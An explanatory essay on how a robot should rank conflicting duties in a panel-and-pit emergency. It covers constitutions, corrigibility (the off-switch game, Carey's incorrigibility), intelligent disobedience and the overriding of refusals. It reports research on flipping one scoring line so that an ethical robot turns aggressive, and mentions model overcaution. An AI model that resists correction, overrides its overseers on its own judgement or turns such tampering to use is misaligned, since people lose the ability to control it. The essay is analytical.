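The robot sensibly holds on and shouts, but its reasoning is crude. One norm covers every injury, so a bruised shoulder counts the same as a death, and the robot compares only the chances that somebody gets hurt. If the chance of injuring the fitter were 30%, it would let go, however bad the injury.

The designer can improve on this by weighting death and injury separately. If a fatal fall keeps its weight of 40,000 and the fitter's likely injury gets 20,000, letting go has a total penalty of 10,001 and the robot drops the panel. It would hold on only if the injury's weight were above about 32,000, four-fifths of the weight of a death. Raising the instruction's weight from 1 to 1,000 would change none of these choices.

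Somebody therefore has to decide how many crushed legs are as bad as one death. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires the designer to write the norms and weights in advance. They suggest combining it with ways of learning norms from spoken instructions or from watching people. A robot could perhaps learn this way that people dislike interruptions, but it could hardly learn how much weight to give an injury to the fitter's legs, because it would need to watch many people choose between grave injuries. A site's norms also change, for example when a crew removes the fence around a pit. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) addresses planning under such changes.

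The method also assumes that the robot knows every probability in its world, and the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, there are 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms for every ordinary action, and with 20 there are more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using rules of thumb to pick the few norms that are likely to matter.

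### Simulated consequences

In each round, Winfield and colleagues' rescue robot simulated about 30 possible moves on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal, looking ten seconds ahead. The published rule gives the human strict priority, but the working robot added up scores for each move. One score rewarded progress towards the goal. A stronger one rewarded moving towards a stand-in for the human, but only when the stand-in was about to reach the hole.

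Winfield and colleagues found that in 14 of 33 runs, the robot wavered between two stand-ins and saved neither. This was partly because it ran each simulation with no memory of the last one. That helped it correct its mistakes, since the stand-ins didn't travel in perfectly straight lines, but it also meant the robot had no reason to finish a rescue just because it had started it. The robot did better when small differences in timing made one danger appear before the other.

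Vanderelst and Winfield later made their robot change its behaviour only when the best option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. In a near tie, a robot with this rule would carry on with what it was already doing, so the panel robot would keep holding the panel. That prevents wavering but might save nobody in Winfield's experiment, where the robot's original course led to its own goal. A better rule for that case is to pick one of two equally bad outcomes at random and stick to it, as Asimov's later robots do in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*. A reader quoted the novel in a comment on the blog post by Winfield and colleagues.

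One advantage of simulation in the panel case is that the robot doesn't need a stored rule about panels and pits, because it can predict that the second worker will fall and that blocking the path will prevent the fall. When a journalist from Elektor suggested that nobody could program a response to every situation, Winfield replied that his team had hard-coded only how the robot chooses between alternatives. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues for the approach on practical grounds, since a robot can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build one that reasons from duties or virtues.

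However, good predictions don't tell the robot how to trade one person's injury against another's. Suppose it predicts these severities:

| Action | Fitter | Second worker | Sum | Worst injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the panel fast, then go | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Let go at once | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that minimises the sum of the injuries lets go at once, while one that minimises the worst injury lowers the panel first. Both use the same simulation, so the designer still has to choose a ranking rule. Simulation is therefore better understood as a source of predictions for a fixed order or a set of weights than as an alternative to them. Dennis and colleagues' procedure already combines simulated outcomes with a fixed order.

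The predictions can also be wrong. In the 2014 experiments, the researchers programmed the layout of the arena in advance, so the robot couldn't respond to changes around it. A panel robot would have to predict how a heavy sheet falls and which way a startled fitter jumps. The more detailed the simulation, the fewer actions the robot can test in the time available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the first robot evaluated every action on its grid, while the later NAO robot sampled only a few. The NAO considered at most five destinations about once a second, which would allow around four rounds before the second worker reached the pit.

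### From helpful to harmful in one line

Vanderelst and Winfield warn in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that anyone who can edit an ethical robot's decision mechanism can easily turn it to harmful ends. In their simple game, a stand-in for a human had to choose between two buttons on the floor, and a robot knew which one was correct. The robot could do nothing, go to either button or point to either button. It predicted how each action would turn out for the stand-in and for itself.

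The researchers changed only the line of code that gave each action its score:

- **Helpful:** the score was the stand-in's predicted result. The robot pointed out the correct button when the stand-in headed for the wrong one.
- **Competitive:** the score was the robot's own result. It went to the correct button itself and sometimes blocked the stand-in.
- **Aggressive:** the score was the stand-in's result with a minus sign. It pointed a stand-in who was about to win towards the wrong button.

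Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, owners who choose bad settings and, above all, hackers who might alter a whole fleet of driverless cars. They consider encrypting the ethical rules, or having each robot check its rules against a secure server and disable them if the check fails. They doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker, and seriously question building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

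Their experiment shows that a robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to harm them. The other two mechanisms have the same weakness, since an attacker could reverse a priority list or make a weight negative. But the conclusion seems too strong for the panel robot. Anyone who can rewrite its software can make it drop the panel, even if the robot has no model of human welfare. Leaving out the ethical mechanism would reduce that risk very little, and the robot would no longer warn the second worker. The argument is stronger for robots that give advice, because a robot needs to understand what people want to mislead them well.

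### How the three compare

| | Speed | Predictability | Ease of checking | Behaviour under uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | Very fast once the robot has its predictions | High, because people can learn the order | A model checker can cover every combination of a few outcomes | Tiny risks defeat any task unless there is a threshold |
| Weighted norms | Slow to plan, and much slower with each extra norm | Low when two plans have similar costs | Anyone can redo the sums, but every weight needs a defence | Uses probabilities, but needs to know them all |
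| Simulated consequences | About 30 moves per half second in a simple arena | Depends on the simulation, and small differences can change the result | The ranking rule is checkable, but the predictions need physical trials | Corrects itself often, but may waver |

Speed is less of an obstacle for weighted norms than it appears from the table, because Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot does most of its planning before it starts to act. In the four seconds of the panel case, it would mostly be following a plan it already had. That works only if the plan covers the situation. If somebody had opened a pit that morning, the robot would have to plan again.

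Predictability matters most to the fitter, who is standing under the panel. A fitter can remember the rule "It never lets go while you are underneath", but nobody can remember that the robot lets go when the fitter's expected injury scores below 16,004. A designer could put the first rule at the top of a fixed order and use weights for everything below it, but the robot would then hold on even if letting go would only bruise the fitter.

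Checking a robot means testing both whether it follows its ranking and whether the ranking is good. Model checking covers only the first. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which concerns risk-based ethical decisions, describes a test that Anderson and colleagues proposed for the second, in which a machine is given a dilemma and its choice is compared with an ethicist's. This would be useful for the panel robot if ethicists agreed on the answer, but they probably don't for moderate injuries.

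### Written rules for robots run by language models

All three mechanisms need a programmer to turn duties into code or numbers. Since language models can follow ordinary sentences, a designer can now write the rules in English instead. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues call such a rule set a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The designer puts the constitution in front of every request to the model, which then checks whether an instruction would break any rule.

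The researchers at Google DeepMind had AI models write most of the rules. The models edited photographs of homes and offices to make the scenes dangerous, for example by adding a small child or a chainsaw. They then wrote instructions for a robot in each scene, and rules against the bad instructions. Other steps merged thousands of rules into shorter lists. The researchers say that people should review any constitution before a robot uses it, and that theirs are for research only.

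They also automated the search for exceptions. A model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to cover it and repeats the process until it finds no more. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the first cut is an injury. The amended law lets the robot act if that minimises harm. This solves the surgery case, but it replaces a fixed order with a weighing of consequences and gives no weights. The panel robot would still have to work out which action minimises harm.

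Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's verdict on an instruction matched human judgements. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. These results concern refusals, since the model judged whether a proposed instruction was undesirable and didn't have to think of a rescue or leave a task.

The example constitutions show that rules written in plain English can conflict in ways that are easy to miss. One has 18 rules, which include putting human safety first, following instructions carefully and getting consent before acting. Another has 306 lines and includes a rule against dropping objects from a height. In the panel case, holding on arguably breaks the rule about human safety, because the second worker will fall. Letting go breaks the rule about dropping things and endangers the fitter. None of these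 rules puts one person's safety before another's, so the model has to rank the two workers' safety without a written method.

Sermanet and colleagues proposed but did not build a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body. Such a check would work better for refusing commands than for the panel case, because if it rejected both "keep holding" and "let go", the robot would still be doing one or the other.

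Leaving the ranking to the model is reasonable only if the model ranks norms well. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. Each model had to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people.

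Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may score much higher, but the types of error may change less. More than 70% of the mistakes came from reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% came from misreading the scene. Among better models, a larger share of the mistakes came from ranking the norms wrongly, perhaps because these models had stopped choosing actions that made no sense. A stronger model in the panel robot might therefore recognise every duty in the scene and still put the wrong one first.

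## When the robot should defer to human judgement

A robot that can't reliably rank its duties could let a person decide. In the panel case, the fitter is the only person the robot can easily ask, and whether it should accept the fitter's answer depends on its reason for deferring.

### Knowledge and authority

One reason to defer is that the human knows more. The fitter can feel whether the panel is steady, knows if there is room to step clear, and may remember that the crew covered the pit an hour ago. Another reason is that the human has the right to decide, even when someone else knows more. A patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon correctly believes would help, and a fitter may choose to risk a sore back to finish a job.

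With an experienced supervisor who runs the job, both reasons to defer usually apply. But when the fitter says "hold it" without having seen the second worker, the fitter knows less about the pit than the robot does. The fitter also has authority over the work and over risks to their own body, but not over the second worker's life. The robot should therefore treat the instruction as good evidence that someone is relying on its grip, but not as evidence about whether anyone will fall.

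If the robot only needs the fitter's knowledge, it can treat the fitter's answer as evidence, revise its estimate and act on that estimate without strictly deferring. Deferring means following the answer even though the robot's own estimate still differs. Authority can require that, but superior knowledge justifies it only when the human is so much more reliable that the robot would probably make things worse by second-guessing them.

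### The off-switch game

The standard argument for deferring to someone who knows more comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. They ask why a robot that is trying to help a person would let that person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind but doesn't know its value to the human, U, which may be positive or negative. It moves first and has three choices:

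- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so it is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

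In the panel case, the action is to let go of the panel and go to the pit, and a veto means the robot keeps holding the panel. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the danger is real, and that leaving has a value of 100 if it is and −20 if it isn't. The earlier comparison of warning and leaving used the same values, and 60% was well above the threshold for leaving.

- Leave at once: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52
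- Hold on: 0
- Ask a perfect judge: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

The advantage of asking is 8, the expected harm from a false alarm that the judge prevents. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 95% confidence it is only 1, and a robot that was certain would gain nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct. But they also show that a robot that is more uncertain than the facts warrant does less good for its user.

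The game has only one human, and only that human's welfare counts. A purely self-interested fitter would always veto, since letting go of the panel can only hurt them, so the robot would learn nothing about the pit. The result applies to the panel case only if whoever answers gives proper weight to the second worker. Most fitters surely would, but a supervisor who isn't standing under the panel is a more neutral judge.

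### What delay does to the result

In the game, the robot loses nothing by waiting. The game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that a human needs time and effort to consider a proposal, and that the robot must weigh this against the value of the answer. Its example is a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. When the human's time and effort are counted, the best policy sometimes includes acting without asking.

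In the panel case, the second worker keeps walking while the robot asks. If the delay loses a share d of the rescue's benefit, asking a perfect judge is worth 60 × (1 − d). That is more than 52 only if d is below 8/60, or about 13%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Leave at once | Ask a perfect judge, with no delay | Asking is better if delay loses less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 28 | 40 | 30% |
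| 60% | 52 | 60 | 13% |
| 80% | 76 | 80 | 5% |
| 95% | 94 | 95 | 1% |

A harm of 20 represents a fairly minor injury to the fitter. If the harm were 40, leaving would gain 80 if the danger were real and lose 40 if it were not. At a 60% chance of danger, asking first would then be better than leaving at once as long as the delay lost no more than 33% of the benefit. The more a mistake would hurt the fitter, the longer it is worth waiting for an answer.

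In a rescue, though, d is the chance that the answer comes too late rather than a gradual loss of value, because the robot either reaches the pit in time or it doesn't. Suppose the robot needs two and a half seconds to release the panel and block the way. The fitter then has one and a half seconds to hear the question, look round, understand the scene and reply. The robot should leave without asking if more than 13% of replies would take longer than that, which is almost certain. If it has a full minute to spare, it should ask.

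Asking out loud can also help directly. If the robot shouts "Someone's at the pit, shall I go?", the second worker may hear it. In the earlier comparison, a warning did half as much good as a successful rescue (60 out of 120) without hurting the fitter. If the question stops the second worker half the time, asking is worth 0.6 × (60 + 50 × (1 − d)) − 0.4 × 1, or 65.6 − 30d, which is more than 52 as long as d is below 45%.

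The robot can also do useful work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that do office work, such as purchasing, and share one busy person who answers their questions. An agent can submit a question, continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because less of the waiting time is wasted. A panel robot could likewise ask at the first sign of trouble, start lowering the panel, and drop the question if the second worker stops. However, the office model assumes that human answers are always correct, and nobody in it gets hurt while a question is pending.

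The fitter may not answer at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in the Electric Elves, software assistants that rescheduled meetings and did other chores for a research group. When an early version had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

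Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides. A sequence can also include a step that gains time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues prove that the agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. Extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. If a reply is very unlikely, it achieves nothing, and if a reply is very likely, the human would soon have answered anyway.

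A robot holding a panel might shout its question to the fitter, lower the panel for one second and then decide. If the fitter doesn't answer, the robot learns very little about the pit, so it should let go only if its current estimate would have justified leaving without asking.

### A fallible or uninformed judge

Suppose the fitter answers instantly and is right with probability r, whether or not the danger is real. Asking is worth 60r − 8(1 − r), or 68r − 8, which is more than 52 only if the fitter is right more than 88% of the time. At 90%, asking is worth 53.2, and a delay that lost just over 2% of the benefit would cancel the advantage.

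Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that a person allows an action worth U at 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, a fitter would almost never veto a necessary rescue and would allow an unnecessary one 12% of the time, which makes asking worth about 59. With β = 40, the two error rates rise to 8% and 38%, and asking is worth 52.4, hardly better than leaving at once. Their example of an unreliable judge is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, and they say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

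A fitter who hasn't seen the pit is a worse judge than one who sometimes misreads it. If the fitter says "hold it" out of habit, the robot never leaves and asking is worth 0. If the fitter trusts the robot and always says "go", asking is worth 52 minus whatever is lost to the delay. In both cases the answer doesn't depend on the danger, and in the game a robot has no reason to wait for a human whose choice doesn't depend on the value of the action.

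More often, each side knows something that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to this situation. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

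| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing for version 1.0 and approving for version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 and asks only about version 2.0, where a mistake would lose 5 rather than 1.

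Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone. Here neither does, because only the robot has seen the second worker and only the fitter knows whether that worker can get clear. But if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the listener can decide. "Worker at the pit, can I let go?" is therefore a much better question than "Can I let go?" More communication never makes the best achievable result worse, but it can make the best AI defer less often, so counting how often a robot defers is a poor way to judge it.

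The robot should also understand more than two answers. Freedman and Gleave add "wait" to the human's choices of "go ahead" and "shut off", so that the human can reject one proposal without stopping the robot. A fitter who needs half a second to step clear would want to say "wait". If the robot recognised only "go" and "hold", the fitter would have to choose between letting the panel drop and letting a colleague fall.

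### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car knows something that its handler doesn't and has no way to explain it. Mirsky sets out five steps by which an artificial agent could do something similar, based on earlier work by Mirsky and Stone:

1. **Global objectives:** the agent has standing goals, such as keeping people safe.
2. **Local objectives:** it interprets what the person wants at the moment.
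3. **Plan recognition:** it infers how the person intends to get it.
4. **Consistency check:** it tests whether that plan fits both sets of objectives.
5. **Mediation:** if the plan doesn't fit, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

In the panel case, the robot's standing goal is that nobody on the site gets hurt. The fitter wants to fix the panel and plans to stay underneath until the bolts are in, which might take half a minute. The consistency check fails because the second worker will reach the pit in four seconds. Nearly all the difficulty is in the remaining step, mediation. The five steps don't include a rule for choosing between a proposal, a question and an override, though the delay calculation could supply part of one.

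Recognising the plan is most useful before the emergency. Mirsky imagines a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler can't safely navigate. The robot immediately proposes another route. A panel robot that noticed the open pit before it took the weight could ask for a barrier then, when asking would cause almost no disruption.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler and the dog as a game in which a leader proposes an action and a follower obeys or disobeys. Some actions reach the goal, some harm the leader, and others do neither. The follower can tell all three types apart, but the leader can recognise only the actions that reach the goal. In a one-step game, the tree has two branches for each type of proposal, obey and disobey. The payoffs below give the leader's first, then the follower's.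 The follower's penalty for obeying a harmful proposal comes from the version written for training learning agents.

| The leader proposes | The follower obeys | The follower disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An action that reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| A harmful action | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Any other action | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The follower does best by disobeying harmful proposals and obeying everything else. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys, so the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0. If there isn't one, the leader gets 0 whatever they propose. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky regard this as an advantage for designers, because the follower can concentrate on safety without knowing the goal.

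In longer games, the follower can profit when the goal is out of reach and the leader keeps proposing harmful actions, because it earns a point each time it blocks one. Hornig and Mirsky call a set of states a "safety trap" if no action in it reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. The pair could stay there forever, safe but never reaching the goal. A leader who can still reach the goal avoids the trap by proposing only steps towards it. If the goal is reachable at the start and both sides play optimally, the pair reaches it in finite time.

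These results don't carry over to the panel. Only the leader can come to harm in the game, so the follower has no reason to disobey an order like "hold it" to protect a second worker. Disobeying also leaves everything as it was, which is roughly true when a dog stands still at a kerb, but on the building site the second worker keeps moving whatever the robot does. The follower also never mistakes a harmless action for a harmful one, although Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems do.

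### Which refusals a person may override

Slavkovik and colleagues list five tests, devised by Briggs and Scheutz, that a robot can apply before it accepts an instruction:

1. **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it?
3. **Goal priority and timing:** can it do it right now?
4. **Social role and obligation:** does its role oblige it to?
5. **Normative permissibility:** would doing it violate any norm?

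The instruction "Hold it" passed all five tests when the fitter gave it. The third and fifth became doubtful only when the second worker came near the pit, so the robot would have to keep repeating the tests during the task. Accounts differ on what the third test covers. Slavkovik and colleagues say that Briggs and Scheutz don't consider a robot whose own schedule conflicts with a request, while Mirsky says they do consider competing goals.

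Once a robot has refused, the user may want to insist. Slavkovik and colleagues propose different answers for different reasons:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
| --- | --- |
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical | Yes |
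| It is antisocial | Yes |
| It is illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Under one proposal, a user who overrides a robot's refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. For example, a passenger who urgently needs to reach a hospital might force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. If the robot's objection is moral or legal, the user and the robot should first have a structured dialogue, but four seconds would be far too short for one.

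Parts of the table are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the table, a user could override the refusal in one of the paper's own examples, where an assistant won't send phishing emails because it would be wrong. But the people who receive the emails can't consent any more than nearby workers can. The table also lets users override refusals that protect the users themselves, while the paper lists the guide dog at a crossing among the cases where the human should have no power to insist. The difference between knowledge and authority helps with the guide dog case. A blind handler who doesn't know about the car hasn't chosen to take the risk, so the right to take risks with one's own body doesn't yet apply. An override should count only if the user knows what the danger is.

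In the literature on refusals, the closest parallel to the panel case is a nurse robot that leaves one patient waiting for water to help another in cardiac arrest, because the second patient's own robot isn't close by. Slavkovik and colleagues don't think the thirsty patient should be able to insist. Neither reason for deferring supports that patient, who may not have noticed the emergency and has no right to be brought water while someone else dies.

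But the thirsty patient's case would match the panel case only if the robot were halfway through lifting the patient out of bed. Letting go might then break the patient's hip, so "don't let go" would be a plea for their own safety. The table doesn't resolve this case, because either choice endangers someone who hasn't agreed to the risk.

### When the robot is mistaken

The claim that users should never override a refusal that protects other people depends on those people being in danger. Suppose the fitter sees that the crew has laid a steel plate over the pit, which the robot's map still shows as open. The fitter shouts, "It's covered, hold it!" If the fitter can't override the refusal, the robot drops the panel on the fitter even though the plate already prevents the fall.

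Even if its probabilities were accurate, a robot that left at the earlier threshold of 32% would make such a mistake about two times in three in the cases closest to the threshold. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong and that people should be able to overrule them in certain cases, but their table doesn't include this case among them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical argument for more obedience. It studies a robot that takes orders from an imperfect human and infers from them what the human wants. If the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate is never worse on average than blind obedience. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features in the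 model make the robot more obedient. Since real models of people will almost certainly contain errors, Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. With one of their inference methods, a robot should nearly always follow a human's first order, so frequent early refusals are a sign that its model is missing something.

The steel plate is a similar gap in the robot's knowledge. But in the paper's model, the person who gives the orders is also the person whose preferences count. If the panel robot obeys too readily, the second worker suffers for it, so the advice to err towards obedience needs an extra argument to apply here.

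Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, wants a system to accept human redirection even when its code contains errors. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain may not do this, since a mistake in its model can make it wrongly certain. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Carey's work, argues that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. On the building site, an ordinary shutdown could make the robot drop the panel, so the equivalent would be a simple module that locks the robot's arms when the fitter says "hold", whatever the rest of the system estimates about the pit.

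That seems to go too far in the other direction, because it would let the fitter endanger the second worker out of habit. Slavkovik and colleagues' point about consent supports a narrower rule than theirs. The fitter can't accept a risk on the second worker's behalf, but can report that there is no risk. The fitter therefore has no authority to say "I don't care, hold it". But the robot should treat "It's covered" as strong evidence, because the fitter may have looked, especially if the robot's cameras show that the fitter turned towards the pit.

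People can mislead a robot. An article in Quartz from Scheutz's laboratory describes a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so that the robot's ball goes through an open window. A fitter with their legs under a panel has a much stronger motive to say the pit is covered.

The fitter could be allowed to control the robot's grip but not its voice, so that the robot would obey "hold it" but keep shouting at the second worker. A wrong veto would then lose less, because the robot still gives the warning, which on the earlier values is worth 60 if the danger is real and −1 if it isn't. At a 60% chance of danger, obeying the fitter is better than leaving at once if the fitter is right more than 76% of the time, compared with 88% when a veto also silences the robot. A fitter who hasn't looked round is unlikely to reach either figure, so the robot should first say what it has seen. If the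 panel is resting on a trestle, holding it protects nobody, so "hold it" with no reason given shouldn't keep the robot there.

### People and models that comply too readily

A human veto is useful only if the human is willing to contradict the robot. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants first worked with a robot on an ordinary task. They then faced a staged emergency, with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and chose whether to follow the robot's directions.

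The only method the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Yet Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments without an emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

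The researchers considered several explanations other than excessive trust. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. Many were students, who may trust technology more than most people. In the later Hertfordshire experiment, people who believed the polite robot's repeated warning may also have trusted it too much, but that experiment did not include a staged emergency.

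If fitters behave in the same way, many will say "go" just because the robot suggested it. Their approval then adds no information, and asking for it only delays the robot. The robot might get a more independent answer by saying "Look at the pit" than by asking permission to leave.

AI models can be too compliant as well. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often vision-language models decline instructions that a robot can't sensibly carry out. It used 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and 6,069 flawed instructions. Some instructions named an object that wasn't there or could refer to several objects. Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or contradictory, such as handing over a block without touching it. The right response was not to act, and either to acknowledge the problem or ask for clarification.

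The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robot actions, declined only 16.5%, although the best prompting method raised this to 93.6%. That improvement is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that declined every request would score 100% on these instructions. The flaws also depend partly on another AI model's description of each image, and Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the description can carry through to the instructions.

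These results seem to conflict with the overcaution that Claude Opus 5.5 showed in EmbodiSafety, but the tests used different models and tasks. EmbodiSafety is about physical hazards, whereas the flawed instructions were mostly harmless. A model might be overcautious about a knife and still agree to fetch an object that doesn't exist.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* did not test rescue situations. The fitter's instruction, "Hold it", refers to a real panel that the robot can hold, and it made sense when the fitter said it. None of the paper's eight categories of flaw covers an instruction that was sound when given but no longer fits because a new danger has arisen.

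## How people judge the robot's choice, and what an explanation changes

Whether the robot holds the panel or lets it go, the crew will judge its choice, and they may refuse to work with it again if they think it chose badly. Researchers have studied such judgements mainly through vignettes, short invented cases that people read or watch before giving their opinion. The cases are about sacrificing one person for several, choosing whom to rescue, or disobeying an order, and none involves a coworker who relies on the robot's grip.

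### Blame for standing by

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots in the same moral dilemma. They ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person to save many, and blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but still blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

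Later papers describe the blame result slightly differently. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, report that people blamed the robot equally for both choices, and no more than they blamed a human. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people blamed robots almost as much for holding back as for acting. In all three accounts, doing nothing reduces blame more for a human than for a robot. The crew might therefore forgive a human helper who froze under the panel more readily than a robot that did the same.

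In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz tested whether the robot's appearance matters. They ran three online experiments with 633, 941 and 423 people. In the main story, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot, and others saw a humanoid one. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

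| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, mechanical-looking robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The evidence behind these figures is weak. In the first experiment, the difference between the human and robot patterns accounts for only about 2% of the variation in blame. The second and largest experiment did not reproduce that difference, and people blamed the mechanical-looking robot more for acting, as they did the human. In the third, the reported p-value for the result without pictures was .031 (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference). That figure fits a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about .06. With pictures, it was .08.

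Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people hold only mechanical-looking robots to a different standard than humans, because participants judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. But a direct comparison of the two robots in the first experiment found no statistically significant difference (p = .11), so the evidence gives a designer little reason to choose one shape over another for the panel robot.

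Two other results from the first experiment may matter more on a building site. The difference between human and robot disappeared when the story was worded as directing the train "toward the single miner". The crew's opinion could also depend on whether they first hear that the robot saved someone or that it dropped a panel on someone. People also gave agents that acted a higher combined score for trustworthiness, reliability, intelligence and likeability than agents that stood by, even though they blamed the human more for acting. A fitter could therefore blame the robot for letting go and still be willing to work with it.

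Many participants rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent (35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third). Some of them held the programmers responsible instead.

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared people in Japan and the United States. Sundvall and colleagues report that both groups judged a robot more negatively than a human for standing by. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes other work by Komatsu that found no such difference when people judged whether the choice was morally wrong. The 2016 experiments likewise found some sign of a difference in blame but none in wrongness.

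More recent papers haven't settled the matter. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), on liability for generative AI, reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. In another, they blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made mistakes. In a third, they blamed automated drivers more. No replication of the dilemma experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

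### Whom people want the robot to save

In most trolley stories, the agent has to act to save more lives. Sundvall and colleagues point out that people may therefore dislike a robot's inaction because they wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing, rather than because it saves fewer lives.

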